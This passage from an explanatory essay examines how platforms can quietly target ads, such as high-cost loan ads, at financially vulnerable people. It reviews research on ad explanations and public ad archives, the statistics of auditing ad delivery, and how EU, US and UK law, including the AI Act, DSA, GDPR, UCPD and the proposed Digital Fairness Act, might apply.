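An ordinary Instagram ad is labelled, so it hides at most the last three. A disguised ad usually hides all four, because someone who doesn't know a post is an ad won't ask why she was shown it.

Disguised ads can be hard to spot even for people who are looking for them. *CHASM* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,992 posts without ad labels from the Chinese platform RedNote. Annotators judged 612 of these (12.3%) to be paid promotions posing as ordinary posts. On a set of deliberately difficult test posts, annotators working alone were right only 78% of the time. GPT-4o, the best of the untuned AI models, caught 84% of the disguised ads, but more than half of the posts it flagged were ordinary posts. Newer models would probably do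 better. Neither people nor models could see whether a post had been paid for, so the figure of 612 is an informed guess.

The other safeguards depend less on the viewer's own alertness. If she knows an ad is personalised, she can ask whether her sister sees it too. If she knows it depends on her overdraft, she can give a journalist or a debt charity something worth investigating. If investigators know the system was maximising new loans, with no penalty for loans that aren't repaid, they can ask whether the lender should have expected the result.

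### A billboard and a single screen

Suppose a lender puts up a billboard that reads "Overdrawn again? Cash in ten minutes", and 40,000 people pass it. A rival can check the claim, a reporter can photograph the billboard, and a regulator can inspect it. If one passer-by in a thousand complains, the regulator gets 40 complaints about the same words. Most of the people whose scrutiny and complaints protect overdrawn passers-by aren't overdrawn themselves.

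Now suppose the lender shows each of 40,000 people a different message, once. The same complaint rate produces 40 complaints about 40 different ads. None of them looks like part of a pattern, and by the time anyone investigates, the ads are no longer showing. The lender can also use messages it would be ashamed to display in public.

Most personalised ads today fall between these cases. Thousands of people may see the same loan ad. Anyone can judge its wording, but they can't see that it went mainly to people in financial trouble. Platforms offer two remedies: an explanation for the person who sees the ad and a public archive of ads for everyone else.

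### What "Why am I seeing this ad?" leaves out

In 2014, Facebook introduced a button labelled roughly "Why am I seeing this ad?" In the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA) now requires online platforms to give people "meaningful information" about the main parameters that determined who would see an ad.

In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues collected 26,173 ads from 35 Facebook users, along with Facebook's explanations for showing them. They then bought ads aimed at the same users, so they knew which attributes they had targeted. Facebook's explanations gave at most one of these attributes. Facebook chose which one to show based on its type and how common it was, favouring common ones. An advertiser could therefore hide a sensitive attribute by also targeting a common one. If a lender aimed an ad at people who had low savings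 and used a particular phone, the explanation might mention only the phone. Some explanations also suggested attributes that the advertiser had never chosen.

The sample of 35 people is small, but researchers who know the right answer need only a few cases to show an omission. Facebook has since changed its explanations, and advertisers now leave more of the targeting to the platform. That creates a different problem, because an explanation based on what the advertiser chose contains little information if the advertiser made no choices.

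Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, found signs of hidden personalisation in 3,868 Facebook ads from 201 people. Of the ads for local services and events, 67% came with only a generic explanation, such as the advertiser wanting to reach adults in the United States. That description fits over 200 million people, so it can't explain why a particular person saw an ad for a nearby nursery. Castleman and Korolova suspect that Meta's automated audience selection targeted these ads, but they couldn't see which ads used it.

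The researchers also tested whether people could stop unwanted ads. A random half of the participants asked Facebook to show them fewer ads about either parenting or weight control. About a week later, parenting ads made up roughly 14% of ads for people who had made the request and 19% for those who hadn't. For weight control, the figures were 11% and 16%. The study found no statistically significant effect, though it was too small to rule out a modest one. The setting didn't stop the ads, which matters to someone with an eating disorder who is trying to avoid diet products. The test was demanding because the researchers had asked people who weren't already seeing such ads to visit the advertisers' websites.

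*A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi et al., 2026) examined 48,511 ad explanations that users in Germany had received on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X. Facebook and Instagram gave fairly detailed explanations, while YouTube's were mostly general. X sometimes told users only that the reason was not available. When the researchers ran their own campaigns on YouTube, they found that the explanations left out some of the targeting criteria. No platform was specific about where its data came from.

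A complete list of criteria might not help much either. A legal analysis, *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), describes an explanation that listed the size and growth rate of a user's employer and her inferred seniority, but not how these affected the choice of ad. The analysis also infers that the duty to explain doesn't cover secondary factors. An explanation that the loan ad depended on "the time of day and your recent activity" could be accurate without telling the woman that the system was responding to signs of an overdraft.

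### Public ad archives and the fine against X

The DSA also requires the largest platforms and search engines to keep a searchable public repository of the ads they show. According to *Mapping Compliance* (2025), each entry must include the ad, the company behind it, who paid, how long it ran, any groups the advertiser targeted or excluded, and the number of views in each EU country. The European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

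A repository makes an ad's wording nearly as public as a billboard's. But the required entry describes the audience the advertiser asked for, and delivery optimisation affects who within that audience sees the ad. An entry for the loan ad might read "adults in Germany, 3–30 October, 2 million views". It would be the same whether the views went to a cross-section of German adults or mostly to people short of money, late at night.

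Existing repositories also omit much of what they could include. Benzaamia and colleagues found that Meta's repository lists only demographic and location criteria. Google's repository omitted 46.5% of the targeting attributes that users saw in their ad explanations, and X's omitted 28.9%. All three companies' repositories present every criterion as the advertiser's choice, although the researchers' own campaigns showed that the platforms had added some of them. A regulator who relied on such an entry could question an advertiser about a choice the platform had made.

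On 5 December 2025, in its first non-compliance decision under the DSA, the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches. SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) lists these as the deceptive blue tick for "verified" accounts, the failure to give researchers access to public data, and the ad repository. The repository lacked basic information, such as an ad's content and who had paid for it, and delays made it hard to use. Chan reported for the Associated Press, in *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros*, that the Commission closed a case about TikTok's ad database the same day after the company promised changes.

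In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's compliance plan, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). X promised a faster ad repository with better search, more information about each ad, and a way for software to query it. It has until January 2027 to make these changes, and an outside audit will follow. The European Board for Digital Services, which advises the Commission, had called the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit it. X and its owner, Elon Musk, are asking an EU court to annul the fine. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) announced in September that the US government had applied to support them.

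The case shows that regulators can impose penalties for a bad repository, but this does little to help them detect exploitation. Even a repository with every required field would not show which people received the loan ad.

Advertisers also have trouble seeing where their ads go. According to the European Commission's October 2026 study of online advertising, this makes it hard for even ethical advertisers to keep their budgets away from fraudsters and sites that spread illegal content. The consultancy AWO prepared the study, according to a letter from the technology trade association CCIA Europe (2025). The study concludes that filling gaps in EU law could improve transparency and give users more control.

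### Test accounts, volunteers and researcher access

Since the archives don't show who saw what, researchers have to collect that evidence themselves, for example by creating fake users. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, set up three pairs of TikTok accounts, each with one supposed minor and one supposed adult who had the same interests, gender and location. Over ten days the accounts received 7,095 videos, and AI models identified 1,346 of these as advertising of some kind.

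The minors saw few of the ads that companies buy from TikTok, and those ads showed no sign of matching their interests. Promotional videos by influencers and brands, for which TikTok receives no payment, matched the minors' interests five to eight times as strongly as bought ads matched the adults', and unlabelled promotions matched most strongly. The DSA's ban on showing minors ads based on profiling covers only ads that a platform is paid to show.

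This is a real gap, but the study doesn't show that TikTok chose the promotions because they were commercial. TikTok matches nearly all its videos to people's interests, so a girl who watches make-up videos will get more of them, including some that a brand has paid for. The result is also based on only six accounts.

Test accounts let researchers change one thing and hold the rest constant more cleanly than any study of real people can. They are much less useful for studying situational vulnerability, such as debt, because a fake user has no real finances. To imitate someone in debt, researchers would have to know which traces of debt the platform responds to, which is what they are trying to find out.

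Some studies recruit volunteers, who have real debts and real bad nights. The panel study that found more clickbait in older people's Facebook feeds did this, as did the Australian project that analysed people's Facebook ads. But people in a crisis are unlikely to sign up for research, and few would let researchers match their ads to their bank statements. The software that collects the data can also fail. Benzaamia and colleagues' Facebook data has gaps because changes to the site's design kept interrupting the collection.

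Collecting the ads people see is risky because those ads reveal private traits. CHOICE reports the Australian researchers' warning that criminals could use ad blockers, coupon finders and similar browser tools to collect ads secretly and profile the people who use them. A platform therefore has a legitimate reason to restrict such tools, even if it also wants to avoid being studied.

Researchers could avoid many of these problems by getting data from the platform. Before the fine, X's procedures for obtaining data were full of obstacles, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. X has now agreed to provide public data free of charge and to stop forbidding eligible researchers from collecting it automatically. But public data covers only what anyone could in principle look up, so it excludes the private record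 of which ads a particular woman saw at 11.40 pm.

### How many ads an auditor needs

Suppose an auditor has found volunteers who are in debt and a comparison group who aren't. Loan ads make up 2.6% of the ads the first group sees and 2.0% of those the second group sees. This difference is large in practice. If ten million people in debt each see 50 ads a day, it amounts to three million extra loan ads daily.

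With 1,000 ad views from each group, the auditor would expect 26 loan ads in one and 20 in the other. Chance alone typically moves each of those counts by four or five, so the result would mean little. The usual formula for the number of views needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Here the formula gives

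7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0253) / 0.006² ≈ 9,800

or about 10,000 views in each group.

Those views have to be independent, but views by the same person aren't, because a lender that has found a likely borrower will keep showing her its ads. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of views per person and ρ measures how alike one person's views are. With 100 views each and a modest ρ of 0.05, the factor is about 6. The auditor then needs about 60,000 views in each group, from 600 people in debt and 600 others. The Facebook panel had 132 people with at least 30 recorded ads. If one in ten of them had serious debts, the group in debt would have about 13 people.

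Temporary states are even harder to audit. Suppose the auditor is studying only the hour after someone goes overdrawn, and a person sees ten ads in that hour. Even if all the views were independent, the study would need to capture a thousand such hours. If it found a difference, the auditor would still need to rule out innocent explanations, such as a greater need for loans or lenders who had openly asked to reach these people.

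### When every ad is different

The calculation assumes that the auditor can recognise a loan ad and count it. This is easy with ads made in advance, because they reuse the same picture and slogan. If a model writes new text for each person, the auditor has to look for a vaguer category, such as messages that play on shame about money, and decide whether each text belongs to it.

Classification errors make the difference between the groups harder to detect. Suppose 2.6% of messages to people in debt and 2.0% of messages to others play on shame. If the auditor's classifier catches 80% of these messages but also flags 2% of harmless ones, it will flag about 4.0% of messages in the first group and 3.6% in the second. The auditor would then need around 26,000 independent views in each group, by the same formula. GPT-4o's false alarms on RedNote suggest that a 2% false-alarm rate may be optimistic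 for subtle cases.

The auditor can't easily repeat the experiment either. Asking a chatbot the same question may produce a different answer, and the persuasive part may depend on something the user wrote ten minutes earlier. Even a sentence that looks harmless in an archive, such as "you won't have to talk to anyone", could be exploitative if the model wrote it for a woman who had just admitted she was embarrassed to call her bank. An archive of generated ads would therefore need to include the conversations, and publishing those would violate privacy more than the ads do. Salvi and colleagues also point out that conversational systems are hard to audit without access to their objectives, constraints and logs.

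### Even the company may not know

It can be difficult for a platform to tell an investigator which trait its model used. Cai, Shenoy and Gupta, who worked on ad explanations at Meta, describe several models that feed into one another, take in extremely complex inputs and make "nonintuitive connections" between what people do and the ads they get. They add that the company had only a second or two to produce an explanation while the user was looking at the ad. Burgess, Carah and colleagues (2024), in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad*, found that Meta's explanations didn't always match how its system works.

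The overdrawn woman's case shows why a faithful explanation can be hard to give even with unlimited time. Her predicted chance of clicking on the loan ad rose from 1% to 1.5%, which made the ad worth 7.5 cents, compared with 6 cents for the shoe ad. Suppose three signals contributed equally to the rise: the late hour, her repeated opening of the app, and her visit to a page about overdraft fees. An engineer can test each signal by removing it and running the auction again. If the engineer removes any two, the loan ad's value falls to 5.8 cents and the shoe ad wins. But if the engineer removes only one, the loan ad is still worth 6.7 cents and wins, so by this test none of the three signals is the reason she saw it.

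As none of the three signals is an overdraft, the platform can also truthfully deny that it targets people in debt.

This excuses a company only up to a point, because its ignorance is partly a choice if it never looks for a pattern. A company that can't explain one ad may still be able to find out whether people in financial trouble get more loan ads than others do. It has far more than 10,000 views to analyse, and it could recruit volunteers willing to share their financial situation.

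### Why hidden isn't always worse

Open exploitation can do as much damage as hidden exploitation. The problem gambler who sued Sky Betting knew that the emails were advertising, and the purpose of a slot machine in a bar is hardly hidden. Some hidden personalisation does no financial harm, as when a shop advertises useful prams among garden chairs. That may still be wrong, depending on what counts as manipulation, but this is no reason to treat it as more urgent than open exploitation that does harm.

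Hidden influence isn't always stronger either, since the chatbots that had to conceal their sales pitch sold fewer of the sponsored books. Tailored messages also kept most of their advantage when people were warned about them, which suggests that hiding the personalisation does little to weaken their resistance. But information about the personalisation can still support comparison, complaint and proof even if the woman doesn't resist at 11.40 pm, because someone else can act on it the next morning. The experiments on warnings therefore give little reason to think that secrecy is harmless.

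Defenders of the platforms can argue more convincingly that an investigator with access to a platform's logs might prove exploitation more easily online than in door-to-door sales. A salesman who preys on lonely widows leaves almost no trace, so a court has to rely on what the widows remember. A platform records which ad it showed, to whom and when, and what the person did next. Company records have already shown how Sky Betting's models ranked a problem gambler and how Meta's system treats people who click on scams.

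The logs record clicks and purchases but not whether people regretted them, and a company can delete them. Outsiders also seldom see them without a lawsuit, a leak or a regulator's order. Yet Meta can already produce much better evidence than any outside audit. It could run a Lift test on loan ads, randomly withholding them from some of the people whose predicted click rate jumps late at night. A few months later, it could ask both groups whether they had borrowed and whether they were glad they had.

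## What does the law forbid, and what has been proposed?

No general law in the EU, the US or the UK bans an ad merely because a system secretly timed it to reach someone at a vulnerable moment. A regulator always has to prove something more, such as serious harm, a likely effect on the person's decision, or the use of a particular kind of data.

Whether the law forbids the loan ad depends on which of these it requires. Suppose a platform's optimiser again shows the ad to the overdrawn woman at 11.40 pm. The ad carries a label and states the interest rate correctly. Nobody at the platform or the lender planned to reach overdrawn people. She borrows €300, and the loan costs her €40 more than staying overdrawn would have. If she had seen the ad at noon, she would have rung her bank instead.

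### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act comes closest to describing what happened to her. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned a short list of AI practices, including two bans on manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities. A company that breaks either ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, added a ban on "nudification" apps and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but neither change affects these two bans.

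Under Article 5(1)(a), a regulator has to prove four things:

- A company supplied or used an AI system.
- The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Those techniques had the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. They must have appreciably impaired her ability to make an informed decision, so that she decided differently.
- The decision caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

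An ad optimiser that learns from data should count as an AI system. The ban covers the platform that built it and may also cover the lender, although a lender that only buys ads could argue that it doesn't control the system.

Under the European Commission's guidelines on the bans, the word "purposefully" does not excuse the two companies just because nobody meant to exploit her overdraft. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but national regulators will probably start from them. According to the guidelines, a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or from feedback that rewards them, without any human intending it. There is an exception for incidental manipulation, as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions against likely harm. A platform that never checked who was getting its loan ads would therefore be in a weaker position than one that had checked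 and acted on what it found.

It is less clear whether the ad used a manipulative technique, because everything in it was true. One of the guidelines' examples is a system that tailors persuasive messages to a person's data or exploits her individual vulnerabilities. Another is advertising software that secretly infers shoppers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. The loan ad's timing resembles the second example, but the ad didn't use emotion recognition or raise the price.

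To show distortion, the regulator would have to separate the effect of the hour from the effect of her need for money. Under the guidelines, regulators normally consider how an average member of the targeted group would react, but they may consider a specific individual when the manipulation is highly personalised. The regulator only needs to show that the effect was likely. The noon-or-night experiment described earlier would be good evidence.

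The case would probably fail because significant harm would be hard to prove. Financial loss can count as significant harm, and regulators can consider how severe it is, how long it lasts, how many people suffer it and how vulnerable they are. But the guidelines also require the effect on each individual to be material. If 100,000 borrowers each lose €40, the total is €4 million, but a court might decide that none of them suffered significant harm. Significant harm would be easier to prove for a borrower who had to renew the loan five times and then missed her rent.

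The guidelines say regulators should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. The guidelines also protect what they call lawful persuasion. Neither advertising nor using AI to fit ads to people's preferences is manipulative in itself. They describe persuasion as open about a system's aims and manipulation as covert in most cases. Hiding the personalisation therefore counts against a company, but it isn't enough to prove a breach.

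### Which vulnerabilities count?

Article 5(1)(b) applies when a system exploits a vulnerability that comes from someone's age, disability or "specific social or economic situation". Here the regulator doesn't have to identify a manipulative technique or prove that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. It still has to prove that the exploitation distorted that person's behaviour and caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm.

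The third category is the only one that might cover an overdraft. Under the guidelines, it applies mainly to lasting conditions such as extreme poverty but may also cover temporary ones, including unemployment and over-indebtedness. Loneliness doesn't count, because anyone can be lonely whatever their social or economic position. A person who has been unable to pay her debts for a year might qualify, while someone who is €50 overdrawn two days before payday probably wouldn't. The same ad could be illegal to show to the first person but not the second, and the ad auction wouldn't distinguish between them.

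In one example from the guidelines, which closely resembles the loan ad, an algorithm targets ads for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes who are in dire financial trouble, and causes them significant financial harm. But under the guidelines, a system that accidentally affects poor people more than others because of biased training data isn't automatically exploiting them. That changes if the company knows about an unlawful pattern and its likely harm but doesn't correct it.

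This gives a company a reason not to look for the pattern, since finding it could turn an accident into a breach. The ban on manipulation gives it a reason to look, because under that ban a company needs to show that it took precautions. Which incentive is stronger will depend on whether regulators treat a failure to test as an excuse or as negligence.

### Labels, minors and sensitive data

The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets advertising rules that are much easier to apply, because a regulator doesn't have to prove harm or distorted behaviour. An online platform has to mark each ad as an ad, name the advertiser and whoever paid for it, and explain the main reasons for showing it. The platform can't show ads based on profiling to users it knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. It also can't show anyone ads based on profiling that uses what data protection law calls special categories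 of data, which include health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation.

The ban on using sensitive data to target ads applies even if the user consents. In September, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, confirmed that the ban applies even if the platform has a valid legal ground for processing the data (*Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, 2026). A user could agree to let an app analyse her health data, but the platform still couldn't use it to choose ads for her.

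These rules don't stop the loan ad, because the woman is an adult, the ad is labelled, and debt isn't a special category of personal data. A platform can't choose ads for her by profiling her for depression, but it can by profiling her for money troubles, even though either may make her more likely to accept a bad loan.

But financial data can reveal health problems. Repeated late-night payments to casinos, for example, suggest an addiction. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data which reveals sensitive information indirectly can count as sensitive. *Eine verpasste Chance* (Dachwitz, 2026), a commentary for the German site netzpolitik.org, lists "Spielsucht", or gambling addiction, among the categories into which the advertising industry has sorted people. A company that used that category would find it hard to deny that it was using health data. But an optimiser doesn't need such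 a category, and without one a regulator would have to show that the data behind the optimiser's predictions revealed people's addiction.

The largest platforms also have to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, including risks from how they select ads. This duty suits the loan ad better than the bans do, because it covers the whole system and doesn't require anyone to find a particular victim. The Commission could ask a platform whether loan ads were disproportionately reaching people in financial trouble. It would then have to judge whether the platform had done enough about it, which is a much vaguer question than whether an ad had a label.

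### Data protection and the right to object

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies before any ad appears. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their economic situation, interests or behaviour. Predicting whether this woman will click on a loan ad almost certainly qualifies, so the platform needs a legal ground for it.

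In her case, that ground will usually have to be consent, because one of the signals was her visit to another website about overdraft fees. In a 2023 case about Facebook, the Court of Justice largely ruled out using such data for personalised ads without consent. Consent has to be informed, so a platform that hides what it does with her data can't rely on her consent. But it can meet much of this requirement with a notice that mentions "your activity on other websites" and leaves out overdrafts. The UK dispute over the problem gambler's consent concerned a box ticked in much the same way.

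The timing of the information is another problem. The EDPB points out that the GDPR requires a company to inform people when it collects their data, whereas the DSA's explanation comes with the ad, possibly after the data has been processed. Both the notice and the explanation can be too general to mention the overdraft.

The GDPR also limits decisions that software makes alone if they affect someone as significantly as a legal decision would. Most ads don't meet this test. But guidelines that EU regulators endorsed in 2018 give an example very like hers, in which someone in financial difficulty regularly sees ads for high-interest loans, accepts one and falls further into debt. Because the example refers to regular targeting, a single ad might not be enough. If the test is met, the company normally needs her explicit consent. Under the EDPB's new guidelines, a recommender system's choice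 of content could also count as such a decision if it can have serious consequences for a person.

If she objects to profiling for direct marketing, the company has to stop, and she doesn't have to show that the profiling harmed her. She is unlikely to object if the personalisation is hidden. A company can also breach the GDPR without harming her, but she would have to prove some damage, financial or otherwise, to claim compensation.

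The new EU Consumer Credit Directive, which was due to apply from 20 November 2026, adds a more specific duty for lenders to tell people when an offer has been personalised by automated processing of their data. That would help if the lender had calculated an interest rate for her, but it probably doesn't cover a standard offer that a platform chose to show her. It also doesn't require the lender to mention the overdraft.

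### Whose judgement does consumer law protect?

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), adopted in 2005, covers nearly everything a business does to sell to consumers, online or offline. *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), by the European consumer organisations' federation BEUC, calls it a "safety net" because laws such as the DSA and the AI Act have a narrower scope.

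Under the general test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. Professional diligence means roughly the care and good faith people can expect from an honest trader. A regulator needs to show only that the practice was likely to lead the consumer to a decision she wouldn't otherwise have made, and doesn't have to prove that she lost anything.

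In law, the average consumer is "reasonably well informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", which doesn't describe a tired woman who has just gone overdrawn. In November 2024, the Court of Justice made this standard somewhat more realistic by accepting that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. The case concerned a lender, Compass Banca, that offered personal loans together with unrelated insurance. The ruling helps with tricks that work on nearly everyone, but the loan ad she saw depended on her being tired and overdrawn.

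The UCPD sets a different standard for vulnerable consumers. If a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group, and the trader could reasonably foresee this, a regulator judges the practice by its effect on an average member of that group. The members must be vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", a list that doesn't include debt.

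In 2021 the Commission tried to fill this gap with guidance. It argued that vulnerability can depend on circumstances and that regulators could judge a highly personalised practice from the point of view of the individual who experienced it. One of its examples was a company that knows a customer has lost access to credit because he couldn't pay, and targets him with loan offers to exploit his position. The guidance helps regulators, but it isn't binding, and a court could still read the directive's list literally.

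The UCPD's rule on aggressive practices seems to fit better. A regulator considers the timing of the practice and whether the trader exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. But the trader must have been aware of the misfortune. If a marketer at the lender bought a list of overdrawn people and scheduled the ad for midnight, the rule could apply. In our example, nobody knew, so the lender could argue that the rule doesn't apply. The regulator would also have to show that the ad put undue pressure on her, which is hard when she could scroll past it.

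Hiding the personalisation may also be a misleading omission, meaning that a trader left out information the average consumer needs to make an informed decision. A disguised ad clearly qualifies, because the UCPD requires traders to make their commercial purpose clear. It is much less certain that a consumer needs to know why she is seeing a labelled ad, and the answer might depend on the reason. "Because you like running" would change few people's decisions, but "because people who have just read about overdraft fees tend to click" might make her reconsider.

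### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a law that would replace the UCPD. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, could still change or reject it. The new law would apply 12 months after it entered into force, so the older rules will govern the loan ad for some time.

The European Commission says its proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) responds to a mandate to tackle practices including online profiling, "especially where consumer vulnerabilities are exploited for commercial purposes". It would be a regulation, which applies directly, and would replace 27 national versions of the UCPD. A regulation would also let the Commission enforce the law in some cross-border cases, with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

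For the overdrawn woman, the most useful change is the new definition of vulnerability in Article 5(3). It replaces "infirmity" with disability, keeps age and credulity, and adds "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The blog traces the added words to the UCPD's rule on aggressive practices. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable.

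Debt could then count, but only if it was grave enough. Being €50 overdrawn with wages due on Friday might not qualify, but being overdrawn with the rent a month late might. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, lists financial pressure, exhaustion, distress and loneliness as states that can change how people respond to a sales pitch. Milder forms of all four are common, and an optimiser can exploit them even when no judge would consider them grave.

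Article 10 would ban online interfaces designed or operated in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". Unlike the similar rule in the DSA, it would cover every trader with an online interface. The proposal also lists ten design tricks that would always be illegal, including fake notifications and deliberately complicated ways to refuse. If the loan ad led to a page with a hidden "no thanks" button, Article 10 would probably apply. But our ad is plain and truthful, and only its timing is suspicious. A regulator could argue that choosing when to show an ad is part of operating an interface, though that would be a broad reading of a rule written mainly about design.

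Article 12 would ban a trader from targeting ads by profiling if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the person is a minor, or if the profiling uses special categories of data. This would largely extend the DSA's two bans, which refer only to online platforms, to other companies. It could therefore matter for ads in ChatGPT, which the EU has listed as a search engine. It would not stop a trader from using an adult's overdraft to help select an ad.

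The Commission seems to have considered going further. *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reported that it was considering action on personalised ads and prices that target vulnerabilities. *Digital Regulation*, by the law firm Osborne Clarke, described the Commission's concern about ads that use information on a person's emotional or financial distress. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series Topic 3 Personalized Advertising and Pricing* traced this concern to the Commission's earlier review of consumer law, which found personalised ads especially problematic when companies weren't open about them or exploited vulnerabilities.

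According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a broader ban on personalised ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities. Article 12 does not contain that ban. If the blog is right, the Commission left out the one provision aimed directly at the loan ad.

Leaving out the broader ban in Article 12 wouldn't make such ads legal, because the general ban on unfair practices, with its new definition of vulnerability, would still apply. But it would make a case harder to prove. According to the blog, any breach of the proposal's digital rules would automatically count as unfair. Under the broader ban, a regulator would therefore have had to show only that the ad exploited the consumer's vulnerability. Without it, the regulator must also show either that the lender fell short of professional diligence and the ad was likely to change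 her decision, or that the ad meets the tests for a misleading or aggressive practice.

The proposal treats prices differently. Article 13 would ban personalised pricing that is reasonably likely to cause harm if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. It could therefore be illegal for a lender that knows a customer's debts have left her desperate to use her profile to raise her interest rate from 20% to 30%. If the lender instead uses it to show her the ordinary 20% loan at midnight, neither Article 12 nor Article 13 applies, even if she would never have borrowed otherwise.

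"Reasonable certainty" is a demanding standard for software that works with probabilities. If a model gives a 70% chance that a user is under 18, it is unclear whether the company knows this with reasonable certainty, or knows it at all if no employee has seen the figure. Both articles also state that traders don't have to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable. This is sensible, since few people would want every shop to investigate their age and debts, but it means that a company can reduce its risk by not checking.

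The proposal would also require influencers to mark every paid post as an "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration", including posts praising a quick loan. Article 17 would mainly require companies to let people switch off features such as autoplay and uninterrupted scrolling. Those features may be why she was still on the app at 11.40. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission rejected having them off by default, partly because of the effect on business models.

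The impact assessment estimates that all the measures together could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. Dachwitz objects that the measures leave online tracking and the trade in personal data largely untouched. So the data the optimiser used to find her would mostly remain available.

### US law on deception and unfairness

The US has no federal equivalent of the GDPR or of the AI Act's bans. The main general law is the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against deceptive or unfair practices.

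The FTC considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances about something that matters to their decision. If a company aims the practice at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money. An ad disguised as a friend's recommendation could easily be deceptive.

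The labelled, accurate loan ad probably isn't deceptive, because the FTC doesn't usually treat silence as deception unless it makes something else misleading. It would be different if the platform had promised never to use people's financial difficulties to choose ads. In 2023, the online counselling service BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC accused it of sharing customers' health information for advertising despite promising to keep it private. A company that makes no such promise is harder to accuse of deception, which gives companies a reason to say as little as possible.

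The FTC can challenge a practice as unfair regardless of what the company said. It has to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Small losses to many people can add up to substantial injury. If 100,000 Americans each lost $40, the $4 million total could be enough, whereas under the EU's AI Act the case might fail because each person's loss was small.

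The lender would reply that anyone could avoid the loss by scrolling past the ad. The FTC could answer that borrowers can't guard against a tactic they don't know about, and its unfairness policy has long covered sellers who take advantage of obstacles that keep consumers from deciding freely. Secrecy therefore helps the FTC prove unfairness, provided that the secrecy made the loss harder to avoid.

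Weighing the ads' benefits against their harm could decide the case. Suppose the night-time ads lead 100,000 people to borrow, of whom 70,000 lose $40 each and 30,000 save $50 each because their banks would have charged more. The losses come to $2.8 million and the savings to $1.5 million, so the ads do more harm than good. If instead 30,000 people lost money and 70,000 saved, the losses would be $1.2 million and the savings $3.5 million. The FTC would then have a weak case unless it could show that the platform could easily have spared the 30,000 people who were harmed.

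Even when the FTC wins, it can have difficulty getting money back for borrowers. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), which involved a payday lender that had misled its customers, the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC couldn't use its usual method of seeking refunds in court. Its other methods are slower or apply to fewer cases.

Some states have passed narrower laws that directly address personalisation. Since November 2025, New York has required many businesses that set prices using a customer's personal data to display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". Leaving out the notice is itself a violation, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that the price was unfair. But the law doesn't cover the choice of who sees an ad. It also exempts many financial companies, so it probably wouldn't cover the loan even if the interest rate were personalised.

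A Utah law of 2025 goes further, but only for mental health chatbots. Such a chatbot must clearly identify any product ad in a conversation and disclose any sponsorship. The company also can't use what a person writes to decide whether to show her an ad, which product to advertise or how to present it, except to promote the chatbot itself. If the woman told a counselling chatbot in Utah about her overdraft, using that message to select a loan ad would be illegal even if the company clearly explained what it was doing. The ban might not apply if she told a general assistant the same thing.

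A New York law that took effect in 2026 also requires advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers in ads. She would learn from the disclosure that the smiling borrower in a video wasn't real, but not why she was shown the video.

### UK law and the advertising code

The UK kept the UCPD's approach after leaving the EU, then rewrote it in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The new rules on unfair practices have applied since April 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority can now rule that a company has broken them and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, without going to court first.

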